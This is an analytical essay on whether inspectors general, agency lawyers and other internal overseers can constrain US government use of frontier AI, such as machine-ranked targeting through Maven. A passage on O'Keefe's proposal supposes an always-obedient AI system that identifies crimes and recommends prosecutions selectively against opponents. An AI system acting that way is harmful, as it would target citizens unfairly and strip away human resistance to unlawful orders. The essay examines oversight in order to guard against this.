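# Can oversight inside the executive branch constrain government use of frontier AI?

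## What internal executive oversight is and what it is asked to check

Internal oversight means that people or bodies inside the executive branch check its actions. In the United States, these include compliance offices, agency lawyers, chief AI officers (since 2024), inspectors general who audit and investigate their own agencies, and a privacy board that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Much of their work is checking whether agencies follow rules that presidents and their staff set by order or memorandum. Courts and Congress check from outside, but they often learn of secret programmes late or never. So as agencies adopt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, mostly built by private companies), much of the day-to-day checking falls to insiders.

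The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Officers used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command. The campaign totaled 13,000 strikes over 38 days. A strike on the first day hit a girls' school, and in July members of Congress were still demanding the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). No public finding establishes what part, if any, Maven or Claude played in that strike.

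Suppose an official had worried, in the first week, that people were approving machine-ranked targets too quickly. Inside the government, the commander, the Secretary of Defense and the president could have stopped this, but they wanted the campaign. Military lawyers could advise against a strike, but the commander would decide. The Pentagon's responsible-AI staff had filled three of ten authorised posts by that month, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

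Federal law also requires a lead inspector general for any overseas contingency operation that lasts more than 60 days. For the Iran war, the council of inspectors general chose the Defense Department's inspector general on 12 May, according to *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the first report to Congress on the war from the department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG). That was 73 days after the strikes began. The council announced its choice only in June, after a senator's questioning, according to Newhouse's *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* (2026).

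Anthropic, a supplier, resisted by trying to enforce limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon responded by raising the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and by September it was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

### The overseers

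Congress created the modern inspector general (IG) in the Inspector General Act of 1978. An IG works inside an agency and reports to both its head and Congress. The president appoints the IGs of large departments with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint those of many smaller bodies. Laguarda (2021) argued in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* that IGs' core mission is to help Congress oversee the executive, and that they are useful to Congress because they sit inside the agencies. Sherman Funk, a former State Department IG, described the job as "straddling a barbed wire fence" and said that Congress took IGs for patsies while agency managers took them for finks.

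Inspectors general (IGs) have wide access to information. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an IG may see all of an agency's records unless a statute names the inspector general and limits that access. An IG can also hire staff, go directly to the agency head, and subpoena people and companies outside the government, but not federal agencies. The subpoena power could matter a good deal for frontier AI, since a private supplier may hold the usage logs. If an agency refuses a request, the IG must complain to the agency's head and, under a 2022 amendment, notify Congress if the information has not arrived 30 days later. Employees can complain to an IG in confidence, and the U.S. Code forbids reprisals against them.

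The agency head must decide on each recommendation in an IG's audit report within six months of its issue, but does not have to agree with it. Any action must be completed within twelve months of the report. If the head misses the second deadline, the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report until the agency finishes.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. It reviews and advises on counterterrorism programmes. Many government uses of AI mostly fall outside that remit, such as ranking targets in a war against another state or screening benefit claims.

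Compliance offices check that operations follow the law and the agency's own rules. Some are based on statute. For example, a 2007 law requires the main security and intelligence agencies to designate a senior officer for privacy and civil liberties. Others, such as the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff, are based only on internal directives. The Pentagon gave the Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer the job of both spreading AI through the department and overseeing its responsible use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that officials there described the responsible-AI division's task as speeding adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also streamlining regulatory barriers. That task gives staff a reason to find problems early, but also to avoid finding so many that adoption slows.

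In August 2025 the department also moved the office down a level, from the Deputy Secretary to an under secretary, and has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme, as Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

Agency lawyers are the overseers that officials are most likely to consult before acting. A general counsel who calls a plan unlawful can hold it up, because few officials want to proceed against written legal advice. But the agency head can seek a second opinion from the Justice Department, and the president can replace the general counsel.

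Every major civilian agency must also have a chief AI officer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this requirement among 94 government-wide AI duties. The White House budget office set the current requirement in an April 2025 memorandum. Like most civilian AI rules, the memorandum exempts national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military and related purposes.

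That memorandum is an executive rule, a limit that the executive sets on itself and can withdraw on its own. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained more than 100 requirements for agencies, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. An official can also leave an executive rule in force but issue a waiver, which is written permission to skip a requirement in a particular case. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring.

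| Overseer | Legal basis | Access to information | Power to report | Power to block | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Inspector General Act of 1978 | All agency records; subpoenas for outsiders | To agency head and Congress | None | President, after notice to Congress with reasons; agency head at many smaller bodies |
| Privacy board | Statutes of 2004 and 2007 | Agency records, including classified ones, but not covert action | To president, Congress and public | None | President; the statute has no express removal protection |
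| Civil liberties office | Statute of 2007 | Material the officer needs, through the agency head | To agency head, Congress and privacy board | None; advises | Usually the agency head |
| Responsible-AI office (Pentagon) | Internal directives and strategies | Largely what the military services and agencies share | Up the chain of command | None of its own; the services and agencies carry out the guidance | Department leaders |
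| Agency lawyers | Departmental statutes; internal rules | What officials bring them | To agency head | Informal; leaders can seek another opinion | President, for general counsels |
| Chief AI officer | Budget office memorandum | The agency's inventory of AI uses | To agency head and budget office | Some, over high-impact uses without required safeguards; can also waive the safeguards | Agency head |

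### Reporting without stopping

Most of these overseers can report on the government's use of AI, but almost none can stop it. The lawyers and the chief AI officers come closest to having that power, but the people they would have to stop can fire them at will. The president can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump has removed many of them since January 2025.

The Act normally forbids an agency head to prevent an IG from carrying out any audit or investigation or issuing any subpoena (HUD OIG). Congress made exceptions, including one for the Pentagon. Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code puts the Pentagon's IG under the Secretary of Defense's "authority, direction, and control" wherever an inquiry needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, certain criminal investigations, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten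 national security. The Secretary may forbid or halt an inquiry in those areas after determining that national security interests require it. The IG must then tell the committees of Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary must send them reasons within another 30.

The U.S. Code gives the Attorney General and the secretaries of Homeland Security and the Treasury similar power over their departments' inspectors general. A separate statute gives the director of the CIA such power over that agency's inspector general. These five officials run much of the government's policing, intelligence and military work, where outsiders would find a harmful use of AI hardest to see.

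Ranking targets for a war involves operational plans and intelligence, so an inquiry into the Iran case could proceed only if the Secretary allowed it. A secretary might still allow one. In February 2026, eighteen days before the war, the Pentagon's IG completed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had integrated Maven. DoD OIG (2026) lists the report as classified. Department leaders and cleared members of Congress can act on a classified report, but journalists, courts and allied governments mostly cannot, and internal findings often need their pressure to have an effect.

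### What they oversee

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Maven, which dates from 2017, picks out objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives more routine examples, such as predicting when equipment will need repair and matching personnel to jobs.

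The figure of 378 is the department's own count, so an overseer who starts from the inventory is relying on what the operators chose to declare. An entry may be a maintenance tool or a weapon's targeting system, and many entries will not involve a frontier model. Such lists may also be incomplete. When GAO reviewed the inventories of civilian agencies in 2023, it counted about 1,200 current and planned uses and found some of the data incomplete or wrong.

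General-purpose models are spreading beyond any such list. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal where its staff could already use Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems each did one task and stayed fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. A reviewer could test an older system once, but has to keep checking which version of a general-purpose model people are using and what they are using it for.

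### Why the Government Accountability Office is an outside body

Several of the facts above come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its auditors do work much like an inspector general's, but GAO is part of the legislative branch (GAO 2026). A provision in a Senate committee report prompted its review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, from candidates recommended by a congressional commission, but only Congress can remove him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

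A secretary cannot order GAO's auditors to stop an audit, and the president cannot dismiss the person who signs it. This independence also gives GAO less access to the executive branch. While GAO was compiling its 2025 list of federal AI requirements, the White House budget office, which writes many of them, declined to meet its auditors. When an agency changes course after a GAO report, that is a result of oversight by Congress, and counting it as a success for internal oversight would make internal oversight look more effective than it is.

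### Constraint, and five questions to test for it

An overseer constrains leaders when its work stops, narrows or delays a use of AI that they wanted, or makes them lose something they value because of that use. An audit that uncovers fraud by a contractor is useful, but it does not constrain the agency's leaders, because they wanted the fraud to end too. A critical report that leaders ignore is not a constraint either, unless they lose something because of it, such as money from Congress or an ally's cooperation. Officials may also never propose a plan because they expect the lawyers to refuse it, and this kind of constraint leaves hardly any trace. Any tally of known cases will therefore miss some of what overseers achieve. It will also miss abuses that no overseer found.

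Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. Did the overseer learn of the practice, and from whom? An agency that volunteers the facts is in a different position from one that a whistleblower or a newspaper exposes.
2. Did the overseer report it, and could anyone outside the agency read the report?
3. Did the practice change? A new policy document is weak evidence of this, and an end to the practice is strong evidence.
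4. Who forced the change? The candidates are the overseer, the agency's own leaders, and outside backing: pressure from courts, Congress, the press, allies or suppliers.
5. How long did it take?

The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian deaths is a recent case to test them on. The department adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022, and Congress wrote parts of the programme into law. The department's inspector general assessed how well it had carried out the plan and issued the evaluation in May 2026, with a redacted version for the public (DoD OIG, 2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the evaluators found officials were in effect shutting down parts of the programme, possibly in breach of federal law. The inspector general therefore learned of the practice and reported it publicly.

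The answer to the third question is less encouraging so far. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had sharply cut the staff of its civilian protection centre while the military increased its use of AI, including Maven, both to choose targets and to limit civilian harm. The fourth question has no answer yet because no change is on record.

The fifth question matters more for AI than for most of what inspectors general audit. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. An agency head may lawfully take six months to decide how to respond to an inspector general's recommendation about one of those models, and the department may have adopted newer ones by then.

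## The case that checks inside the executive can work

People who think internal oversight can restrain leaders usually start from the belief that Congress has largely stopped restraining them. The usual reference is *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) by Neal Katyal, a Georgetown law professor who was lead counsel in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the 2006 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Bush's military commissions for suspected terrorists. Katyal argued that if presidents are going to make the big decisions anyway, the separation of powers has to work inside the executive as well, with its parts checking one another.

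His evidence came from the years after 11 September 2001. Congress authorised the use of military force within a week of the attacks and passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after them, but then did very little. It passed no law on whether the president could detain US citizens as enemies, and for years it neither approved nor regulated the commissions.

Party loyalty was part of the reason, but Katyal also blamed the rules. Until the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress could cancel many executive actions by its own vote, without the president's signature. Now it normally has to pass a bill, and if the president vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override. A president can read a vague statute broadly, rely on the courts to defer to that reading in foreign affairs, and use the veto to stop Congress from correcting it. Katyal still thought a Congress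 that checked the president would be better, and offered divisions inside the executive as the second-best arrangement.

### Agencies that overlap

Katyal wanted more than one agency to have a say in the same decision. If the State and Defense Departments both have authority over the treatment of prisoners, each has to persuade the other before the question reaches the president. They have different jobs and answer to different constituencies, so they tend to notice different problems. Their argument slows down a bad plan and gives the president information that a single department might leave out. Franklin Roosevelt deliberately gave his officials overlapping assignments and often knew more than the people briefing him, while Eisenhower, who preferred orderly reporting, tended to learn the details last.

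State and Defense already overlapped in 2001, and Katyal admitted that this had not prevented the excesses of the war on terror. White House officials hid the final details of the military commission plan from the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and the Secretary of State, Colin Powell. Where agencies did get a hearing, political pressure distorted the process. So he proposed a statute that would require the White House to consult the relevant agencies when time permits. This would address the exclusion of agencies, but it would do much less to constrain a president who consults them all and ignores their advice.

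### Staff who can object

Overlap between agencies is of little use if their staff are afraid to disagree. Katyal's model was the Foreign Service, the career corps of US diplomats. Since 1971, any officer has been able to use its Dissent Channel to send a disagreement to the State Department's policy planning staff, who pass it to the Secretary of State. In most cases the department must acknowledge a dissent within two days and give a substantive reply within two months. Boards that include outsiders decide promotions from written evaluations, so an officer depends less on the goodwill of a political appointee.

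The Foreign Service also gives mid-level officers an annual prize for constructive dissent, the Rivkin Award, whether or not they used the channel. All 22 who won it between 1968 and 1992 later reached the senior ranks, and half had served as ambassadors by 2002. But the service chose to praise these dissenters, and the figures don't show how other dissenters fared or whether any policy changed.

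Most civil servants have weaker protection than Foreign Service officers. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 makes it hard to fire them for speaking out, but political appointees control many promotions, so those who object may keep their jobs but never be promoted. The number of presidential appointees also grew, from barely 200 under Roosevelt to about 3,000 in 1989. Katyal wanted to extend the Foreign Service's promotion rules and something like its Dissent Channel to other agencies.

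### A judge inside the executive

When agencies disagree about the law, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel settles the dispute. Political appointees run the office, which also advises the president. Katyal thought one office could not both settle these disputes and advise the president.

His main example was the Geneva Conventions. In January 2002 John Yoo, a deputy in the office, wrote a memorandum concluding that the Conventions did not cover certain detainees. The State Department's legal adviser disagreed strongly and Powell complained to the White House, but the attorney general defended Yoo and the president adopted his position. Katyal's *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), a shorter version of the argument, lists positions the office took after 2001 that the Supreme Court later rejected, including its views on the commissions and on whether detainees at Guantánamo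 could challenge their detention in federal court.

Katyal proposed that the Office of Legal Counsel keep its advisory work but hand disputes over to a new Director of Adjudication. The director would serve a four-year term overlapping two presidential terms, and the president could dismiss the director only for cause. Agencies, and perhaps individual employees, could refer legal questions to the director. The director would hear both sides, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel often hears from a single agency.

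### Exceptions for emergencies

Because presidents sometimes have to act fast, Katyal's proposal would let them override any of these checks, but each override would trigger a report to Congress. He had helped to draft similar Justice Department regulations, under which the attorney general can block a special prosecutor's decision but must then notify Congress. He expected presidents to use the override rarely, because they would fear the publicity and know that they lacked the director's expertise. If there was no time to consult other agencies, they could still examine the decision afterwards.

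This depends on Congress reacting to the report, but the argument started from Congress's inaction. Katyal conceded that a Congress controlled by the president's party might do nothing. For such periods, he suggested letting the minority party hold its own oversight hearings and appoint two ombudsmen in each agency to take complaints from whistleblowers. He did not think the existing inspectors general filled this role, because they concentrated on fraud and mismanagement rather than on whether a policy was sound.

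### Leaders, civil servants and the public

Katyal wrote mainly about national security. Jon Michaels, also a law professor, made a similar argument about domestic agencies in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* (2015). He sees three rivals in every agency, each able to stop the others from taking over: the leaders the president appoints, the career civil service, and members of the public who take part in the agency's decisions or hold it to account in court.

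Michaels argued that civil servants can push back partly because the law protects an employee who refuses an order to do something illegal. Leaders also need them, since a few appointees cannot draft the rules, do the research or run the programmes. He thought checks inside the executive were steadier than Congress and the courts, which he compared to the Greek gods, who interfere in mortal lives but are fickle and easily distracted.

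He acknowledged that this is stylised. He described leaders as dangerously political and civil servants as upstanding to capture a fear and a hope, and he knew that neither always comes true. He also noted that agencies often exclude the public from decisions on defence and foreign affairs, so his scheme suits an agency that screens benefit claims much better than one that picks military targets. *Complexity as Constraint*, a response to his article, puts more weight on the size of the government and the variety of interests inside it. Those do work against concentrated power, but they don't make any particular office responsible for stopping any particular abuse.

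### What insiders have that courts and legislatures lack

Insiders have security clearances, work on the same subject for years, and see documents as people write them. Congress also has too few employees to follow most of what agencies do. Michaels cites a count by the law professor Eric Posner, who found about ten civilian federal employees for every employee of Congress early in the New Deal and nearly 44 in 2010.

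Katyal is most concerned with the timing of checks. In 2012 Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, argued that the press, leaks and the growing role of law in warfare now constrain wartime presidents well enough. Katyal (2013) replied in *Stochastic Constraint* that these checks come after the president has acted, when he has already claimed as much power as he dared and everyone else is bargaining to reduce it. Courts also lack daily intelligence briefings and trained foreign policy staff, and Congress may lack current intelligence.

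His 2006 essay adds that a president who will soon leave office may gain from a creative reading of the Geneva Conventions, while the military lives with the consequences for decades. Career staff have more reason to care about those consequences.

*Hamdan* shows the problem with late checks, since Bush ordered the military commissions in November 2001 and the Supreme Court did not rule against them until June 2006. But it is also an awkward case for Katyal, because the White House had kept the plan from its own national security adviser, and a court eventually stopped the commissions after insiders had been unable to.

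### What the view predicts for AI

Neither Katyal nor Michaels discussed AI in these works, but the argument extends to it fairly easily. Suppose the Pentagon wants to use a new model to rank targets. A tester with a clearance finds that the model often mistakes schools for barracks, and sees in the logs from a trial that officers approve most of its suggestions within seconds. No court would see any of this in time, and Congress might hear of it a year later, if at all. The tester can object before the first strike, when the model is still easy to fix or drop.

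Under Katyal's design, the tester could also raise the objection through a dissent channel. State Department lawyers would have a say on what the laws of war require, and a neutral official would settle the legal dispute. The president could go ahead anyway, but would have to report it to Congress.

If this view is right, internal reviewers will stop, narrow or delay some uses of AI before deployment. This should happen more often where reviewers can see test results and logs, where they cannot easily lose their jobs, and where a second agency is involved. It should happen less often where one office must both promote and police AI, as the Pentagon's does. Katyal made a very similar complaint about the Office of Legal Counsel.

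Two features of frontier AI seem to weaken the prediction. Katyal's consultation rule applies only when time permits, and a department that has to adopt new models within 30 days of release will often decide it has no time to consult. The models also come mostly from private companies, and Michaels warned that contracting lets agency leaders sideline their rivals in the civil service. If a supplier's model does analysis that career staff used to do, leaders may need the staff less and have less reason to listen to them.

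### Howell's reply

William Howell, a political scientist, replied to Katyal in *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency*. He argued that a president who politicises the executive can defeat designs of this kind, so the checks that matter have to be political. The two agreed on a good deal, and Katyal had cited an article by Howell and Terry Moe to explain why Congress so rarely reverses a president. They disagreed about whether the bureaucracy is any harder for a president to control.

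There are good reasons to doubt that overlapping agencies will constrain a president. Moe has argued that presidents want "responsive competence" from officials, not neutral competence. A president who fills two overlapping agencies with loyalists gets the same advice from both. Katyal himself conceded that a strong president can frustrate two agencies almost as easily as one, and that the more power an official has, the more tempting it is to put a loyalist in the post. The New Rambler Review's *Populism, the Deep State, and the Unitary Executive* quotes a book on the presidency as saying that an entrenched bureaucracy and a president who demands full control "draw each other out". Stronger internal checks might therefore provoke a president to take over the agencies that are supposed to provide them.

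Katz (2023) reports that democratic backsliding almost always begins with a takeover of the civil service. This gives some support to the case for internal checks, since would-be strongmen apparently find civil servants worth removing, but it is also evidence that they succeed in removing them. Katz adds that the takeover is procedurally lawful in its early stages, and that judges have no clear standard for how much politicisation is too much.

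Katyal answers this kind of objection by saying that his checks are modest and need only make bad decisions harder to make. He gave a similar answer to Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor who doubted that an American bureaucracy could check anyone, because presidents and members of Congress both interfere with it and presidents respond by packing agencies with loyalists. Katyal agreed that American officials would never have the standing of European ones. But the Foreign Service had become capable and fairly independent under the same constitution, and he saw no reason why other agencies could not do the same.

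Another worry is that internal checks would add to gridlock when the president faces a hostile Congress. Katyal replied that the president can override the checks, and that Congress could limit some of them, such as minority hearings, to periods of one-party government.

Katyal also had to explain why an inert Congress would pass his reforms. He thought broad changes in design are easier to enact than specific policies because many interest groups find something in them to like, and he cited the Homeland Security Act of 2002 as an example. That law shows that Congress can redesign the executive, but it weakened civil service protections for about 170,000 workers, the opposite of what Katyal wanted.

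### What would count against the view

Congress never created the Director of Adjudication or the minority party's ombudsmen, so a supporter can blame almost any failure on a missing part of the design. Sometimes that will be fair, because an office that nobody consulted is little evidence of what consultation would have achieved. But this defense weakens if presidents keep excluding overseers even where a statute requires their involvement, because a design that leaders can always bypass is a poor one.

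The strongest evidence against this view would be a series of cases in which protected reviewers had the facts and objected before the harm, but leaders went ahead without consequences. The view would also be weaker if presidents routinely overrode their reviewers and the reports to Congress led to nothing. If leaders changed course only after a court or newspaper intervened, early access would be worth much less than Katyal supposed. For AI, evidence for the view would be a case in which leaders wanted a use and internal reviewers stopped or narrowed it before deployment, without outside help.

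## The case that internal checks need Congress, courts or the press behind them

Katyal offered checks inside the executive as a substitute for a Congress that had stopped acting. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, stressed in *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers* (2009) that internal and external checks reinforce each other. Departments worry about an inspector general's report because a congressional committee may act on it, and the committee learns what to act on from the inspector general, who has read the files. If she is right, internal oversight weakens when Congress stops acting, which is when Katyal needed it most. Sinnar (2018) describes a similar "ecosystem", in which internal watchdogs work alongside courts, Congress, advocacy groups and the media.

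### What outsiders supply

Congress created many of the executive branch's overseers, including the inspectors general, the privacy board, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' claims against their agencies. Metzger and Stack (2017) observe in *Internal Administrative Law* that such bodies answer more to Congress than to the president in practice, and that their outside connections arguably give them their influence inside the executive. Metzger and Stack therefore think the success of these bodies is weak evidence that purely internal control works.

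Courts can reward an agency for taking its own procedures seriously. When Metzger and Stack wrote, judges often deferred more to an agency that had acted through a formal procedure. They wanted judges to also consider whether the agency had used its expert staff and tested the decision internally. An agency lawyer could then warn a secretary that the agency might lose in court if it ignored its experts.

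That incentive has since weakened. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Ryan (2025) argues in *The Four Horsemen of the New Separation of Powers* that this and related rulings moved power from agencies to courts. Emerson (2022) had already concluded that expertise seemed to count for little with the Court on politically charged questions. Judges still check whether an agency acted arbitrarily. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency's reliance on outside scientists in place of its own raises doubts about how far a court should defer to its climate rule. This kind of review could help staff at an agency that screens benefit claims with AI. It does much less for staff who review intelligence or targeting,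 because few of those decisions reach a court.

Courts can also weaken internal checks. Metzger and Stack trace how judges came to treat an agency's instructions to its own staff as rules that need public notice and comment, or as promises that outsiders can enforce. Agencies responded by adding disclaimers that their guidance is nonbinding. An agency writing strict limits on its own use of AI would have the same reason to call them nonbinding.

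### Goldsmith and the presidency after 2001

Jack Goldsmith ran the Office of Legal Counsel under President Bush, withdrew its memorandum permitting torture, and resigned. In *Power and Constraint*, Goldsmith (2012) argued that the presidency had become more powerful than ever after the 2001 attacks, and also more accountable. He called the many people watching the executive the "presidential synopticon", according to Kirkus Reviews (2012).

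The watchers Goldsmith described helped one another. Reporting rules from the years after Watergate made officials keep written records, which can leak. Advocacy groups pressed the government with lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Inside the executive branch, the FBI and the military's lawyers cared more about their credibility with Congress and the public than about the president's agenda. Goldsmith thought these pressures explained why President Obama kept so many of Bush's counterterrorism policies after campaigning against them. The policies had already changed by the time Obama took office.

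According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2012 review of Goldsmith's *Power and Constraint*, everyone he interviewed, from officials to activists, thought their own side was losing. He took this as a healthy sign.

Katyal objected that these checks come too late. Zeisberg (2013), in *Review of Jack Goldsmith, Power and Constraint*, added that some of the most important choices never faced a check, such as Bush's decision to treat the attacks as the start of a war. She also doubted that the Supreme Court's rulings against him had changed much, since the justices recognised detainees' right to challenge their detention but kept putting off deciding what that right involved. She quoted the legal scholar Kim Scheppele: "what does it mean to keep winning cases if nothing in fact changes?" Azmy, in *An insufficiently accountable presidency*, questioned whether the groups Goldsmith praised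 had as much capacity as he claimed. Azmy's organisation, the Center for Constitutional Rights, had represented Guantánamo detainees.

Zeisberg's most useful point for later presidencies is that the system Goldsmith describes does not correct itself. Advocates had to work for years to restrain a president who resisted legal limits, which they would not have to do with one who accepted them.

### Inspectors general as an arm of Congress

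Inspectors general (IGs) are the clearest case of insiders who work partly for Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley said in 2020 that Congress could not carry out its oversight duty without them. Laguarda argues that their value to Congress depends on their independence. He quotes Eleanor Hill, a former Defense Department IG, who thought independence mattered most in investigations of very senior officials and audits of an agency head's favourite programmes. He worries that IGs who help their agencies enforce rules against the public become partners of the people they should be checking. An IG who helped run an agency's fraud-detection model would have the same problem when auditing it.

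Inspectors general owe their jobs to the president or an agency head. Huppee (2023) says in *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* that they do not fit neatly into any branch and have practical reasons to follow the executive's lead.

A case from the Department of Homeland Security shows how an inspector general and Congress can work together. Joseph Cuffari, the department's inspector general, had been investigating a $220 million advertising campaign about deportation since at least February 2026. On 2 March he wrote to Congress that Secretary Kristi Noem and her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. He enclosed a response from the department's general counsel urging him not to discuss the matter with Congress. At Noem's next hearing, members of both parties attacked her over the campaign and the obstruction, and the president then fired her in connection with the campaign.

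Cuffari could not stop the campaign or force the department to cooperate. His letter gave members of Congress a documented complaint, and the hearing publicized it. Congress would usually then threaten to pass a law, withhold money or sue, but the president acted first. Goldsmith, who describes the case in Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, suspects that the White House already wanted Noem gone. The case is therefore good evidence that an IG and a committee can bring down a secretary, but much weaker evidence that they can restrain a president.

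He compares two cases at the Pentagon. In 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth discussed strikes on Yemen in a Signal group chat that included a journalist. Both parties' leaders on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an investigation, and the acting IG, Steven Stebbins, completed a very critical report. Later, IG staff proposed to evaluate the targeting of boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. Stebbins's successor, Platte Moring, froze the proposal because he wanted to consult department leaders first and feared that the review "could become highly political". Moring does not appear to have faced bipartisan pressure from Congress to go ahead.

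Goldsmith concludes that Congress is vital to inspectors general's effectiveness. The contrast between the two cases supports him, but they also differ in other ways. Stebbins was a career official, while Moring was a former political appointee, and the press had already exposed the embarrassing Signal affair.

The case of the Labor Department's inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, fits this argument less easily. D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, investigated the Labor Secretary aggressively while she apparently still had the president's favour, and her chief of staff and deputy chief of staff resigned. Goldsmith says he can't explain why the White House allowed the investigation.

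### What remains when a link is cut

Without Congress, an inspector general (IG) can still report to the agency head, but the agency head may be the subject of the report. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy* describes how William Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, publicly accused the president's opponents of mortgage fraud and referred them for prosecution. Under the IG's protocols, he should have sent his suspicions to the IG first. A senior House Democrat alleges that the administration fired the acting IG for talking to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) agreed to review Pulte's conduct. But the White House budget office had told GAO that agencies would cooperate only where audits did not unduly impede the president's priorities, and agencies have since ignored several of GAO's requests for data.

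GAO's trouble is also a reason for caution about the proposal in Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch*. The move could protect inspectors general from presidential interference, but they might lose some of the access that makes them useful.

Without courts, legal protections depend largely on whether the president chooses to respect them. When Trump dismissed inspectors general (IGs) in 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires, a judge declined to reinstate them because Trump could send the notice and dismiss them again. Statutes can still have some effect without a court order. A 2022 law limits who may fill in for a dismissed IG, and the administration has mostly followed it, even though it denies that Congress can limit the president's power to remove officials. As a result, career officials run many IG offices that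 might otherwise have gone to loyalists.

Without publicity, findings like those in the Pentagon inspector general's classified report on Maven can reach only department leaders and cleared members of Congress.

Outsiders can sometimes challenge an agency without an insider's help. In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture demanded that states hand over millions of food-aid records. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, and in October a judge barred the government from cutting off funds to states that refused. The states needed no whistleblower because they received the demand themselves. People whose records an agency feeds into a secret AI system get no such notice, so a challenge to that use would probably have to start with someone inside the government.

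### Congressional approval for particular AI systems

In most of the cases above, Congress or a court reacted to something officials had already done. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress decide beforehand whether the executive may use AI in the functions most open to abuse. O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote the article during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2026 a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in its challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

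O'Keefe does not think the country can rely on the executive's good faith. Soldiers and civil servants can resist unlawful orders, but the government could replace many of them with AI that always obeys. He imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of unnoticed crimes. A malicious government could use it against opponents and leave its allies alone, and defendants can rarely prove that a prosecution was selective.

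He also thinks general statutes would not be enough, because Congress cannot foresee every design choice that affects a system's safety. Even an AI that always followed the law could exploit gaps in it. Developers try to give their models a kind of character for situations that no rule covers, and Congress would struggle to define good character in a statute. Members could more easily judge a particular system, much as senators judge a nominee.

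His process would work like this:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases". His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. A statute bans AI from those uses by default. It makes exceptions for testing and for types of system unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI.
3. The president sends Congress a proposal for a specific system, including its models, safeguards, test results, permitted users and permitted changes.
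4. Congress negotiates and votes on an ordinary bill. It can add an expiry date, or provide that the approval lapses if the agency breaks a condition.
5. Officials and suppliers who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe can hardly imagine the executive's adoption of AI going well without more aggressive oversight by Congress. He considers it reasonable to worry that Congress is too gridlocked, and knows too little about AI, to do this well, and that its dysfunction could deprive the government of useful tools. But he points out that Congress has done this kind of work before. Early Congresses set troop numbers and even daily rations, and members still take part in major defence purchases. To supply the missing expertise, he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, a shared nonpartisan group, and staff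 with security clearances to assess classified systems. He admits that more resources alone are unlikely to make Congress more active.

The default ban addresses gridlock better than the new office. A president can normally act until Congress passes a law, so deadlock favours the executive. Under the ban, a system would stay unapproved if Congress deadlocked. But Congress would first have to enact the ban, probably over a veto, which is the obstacle Katyal described in 2006.

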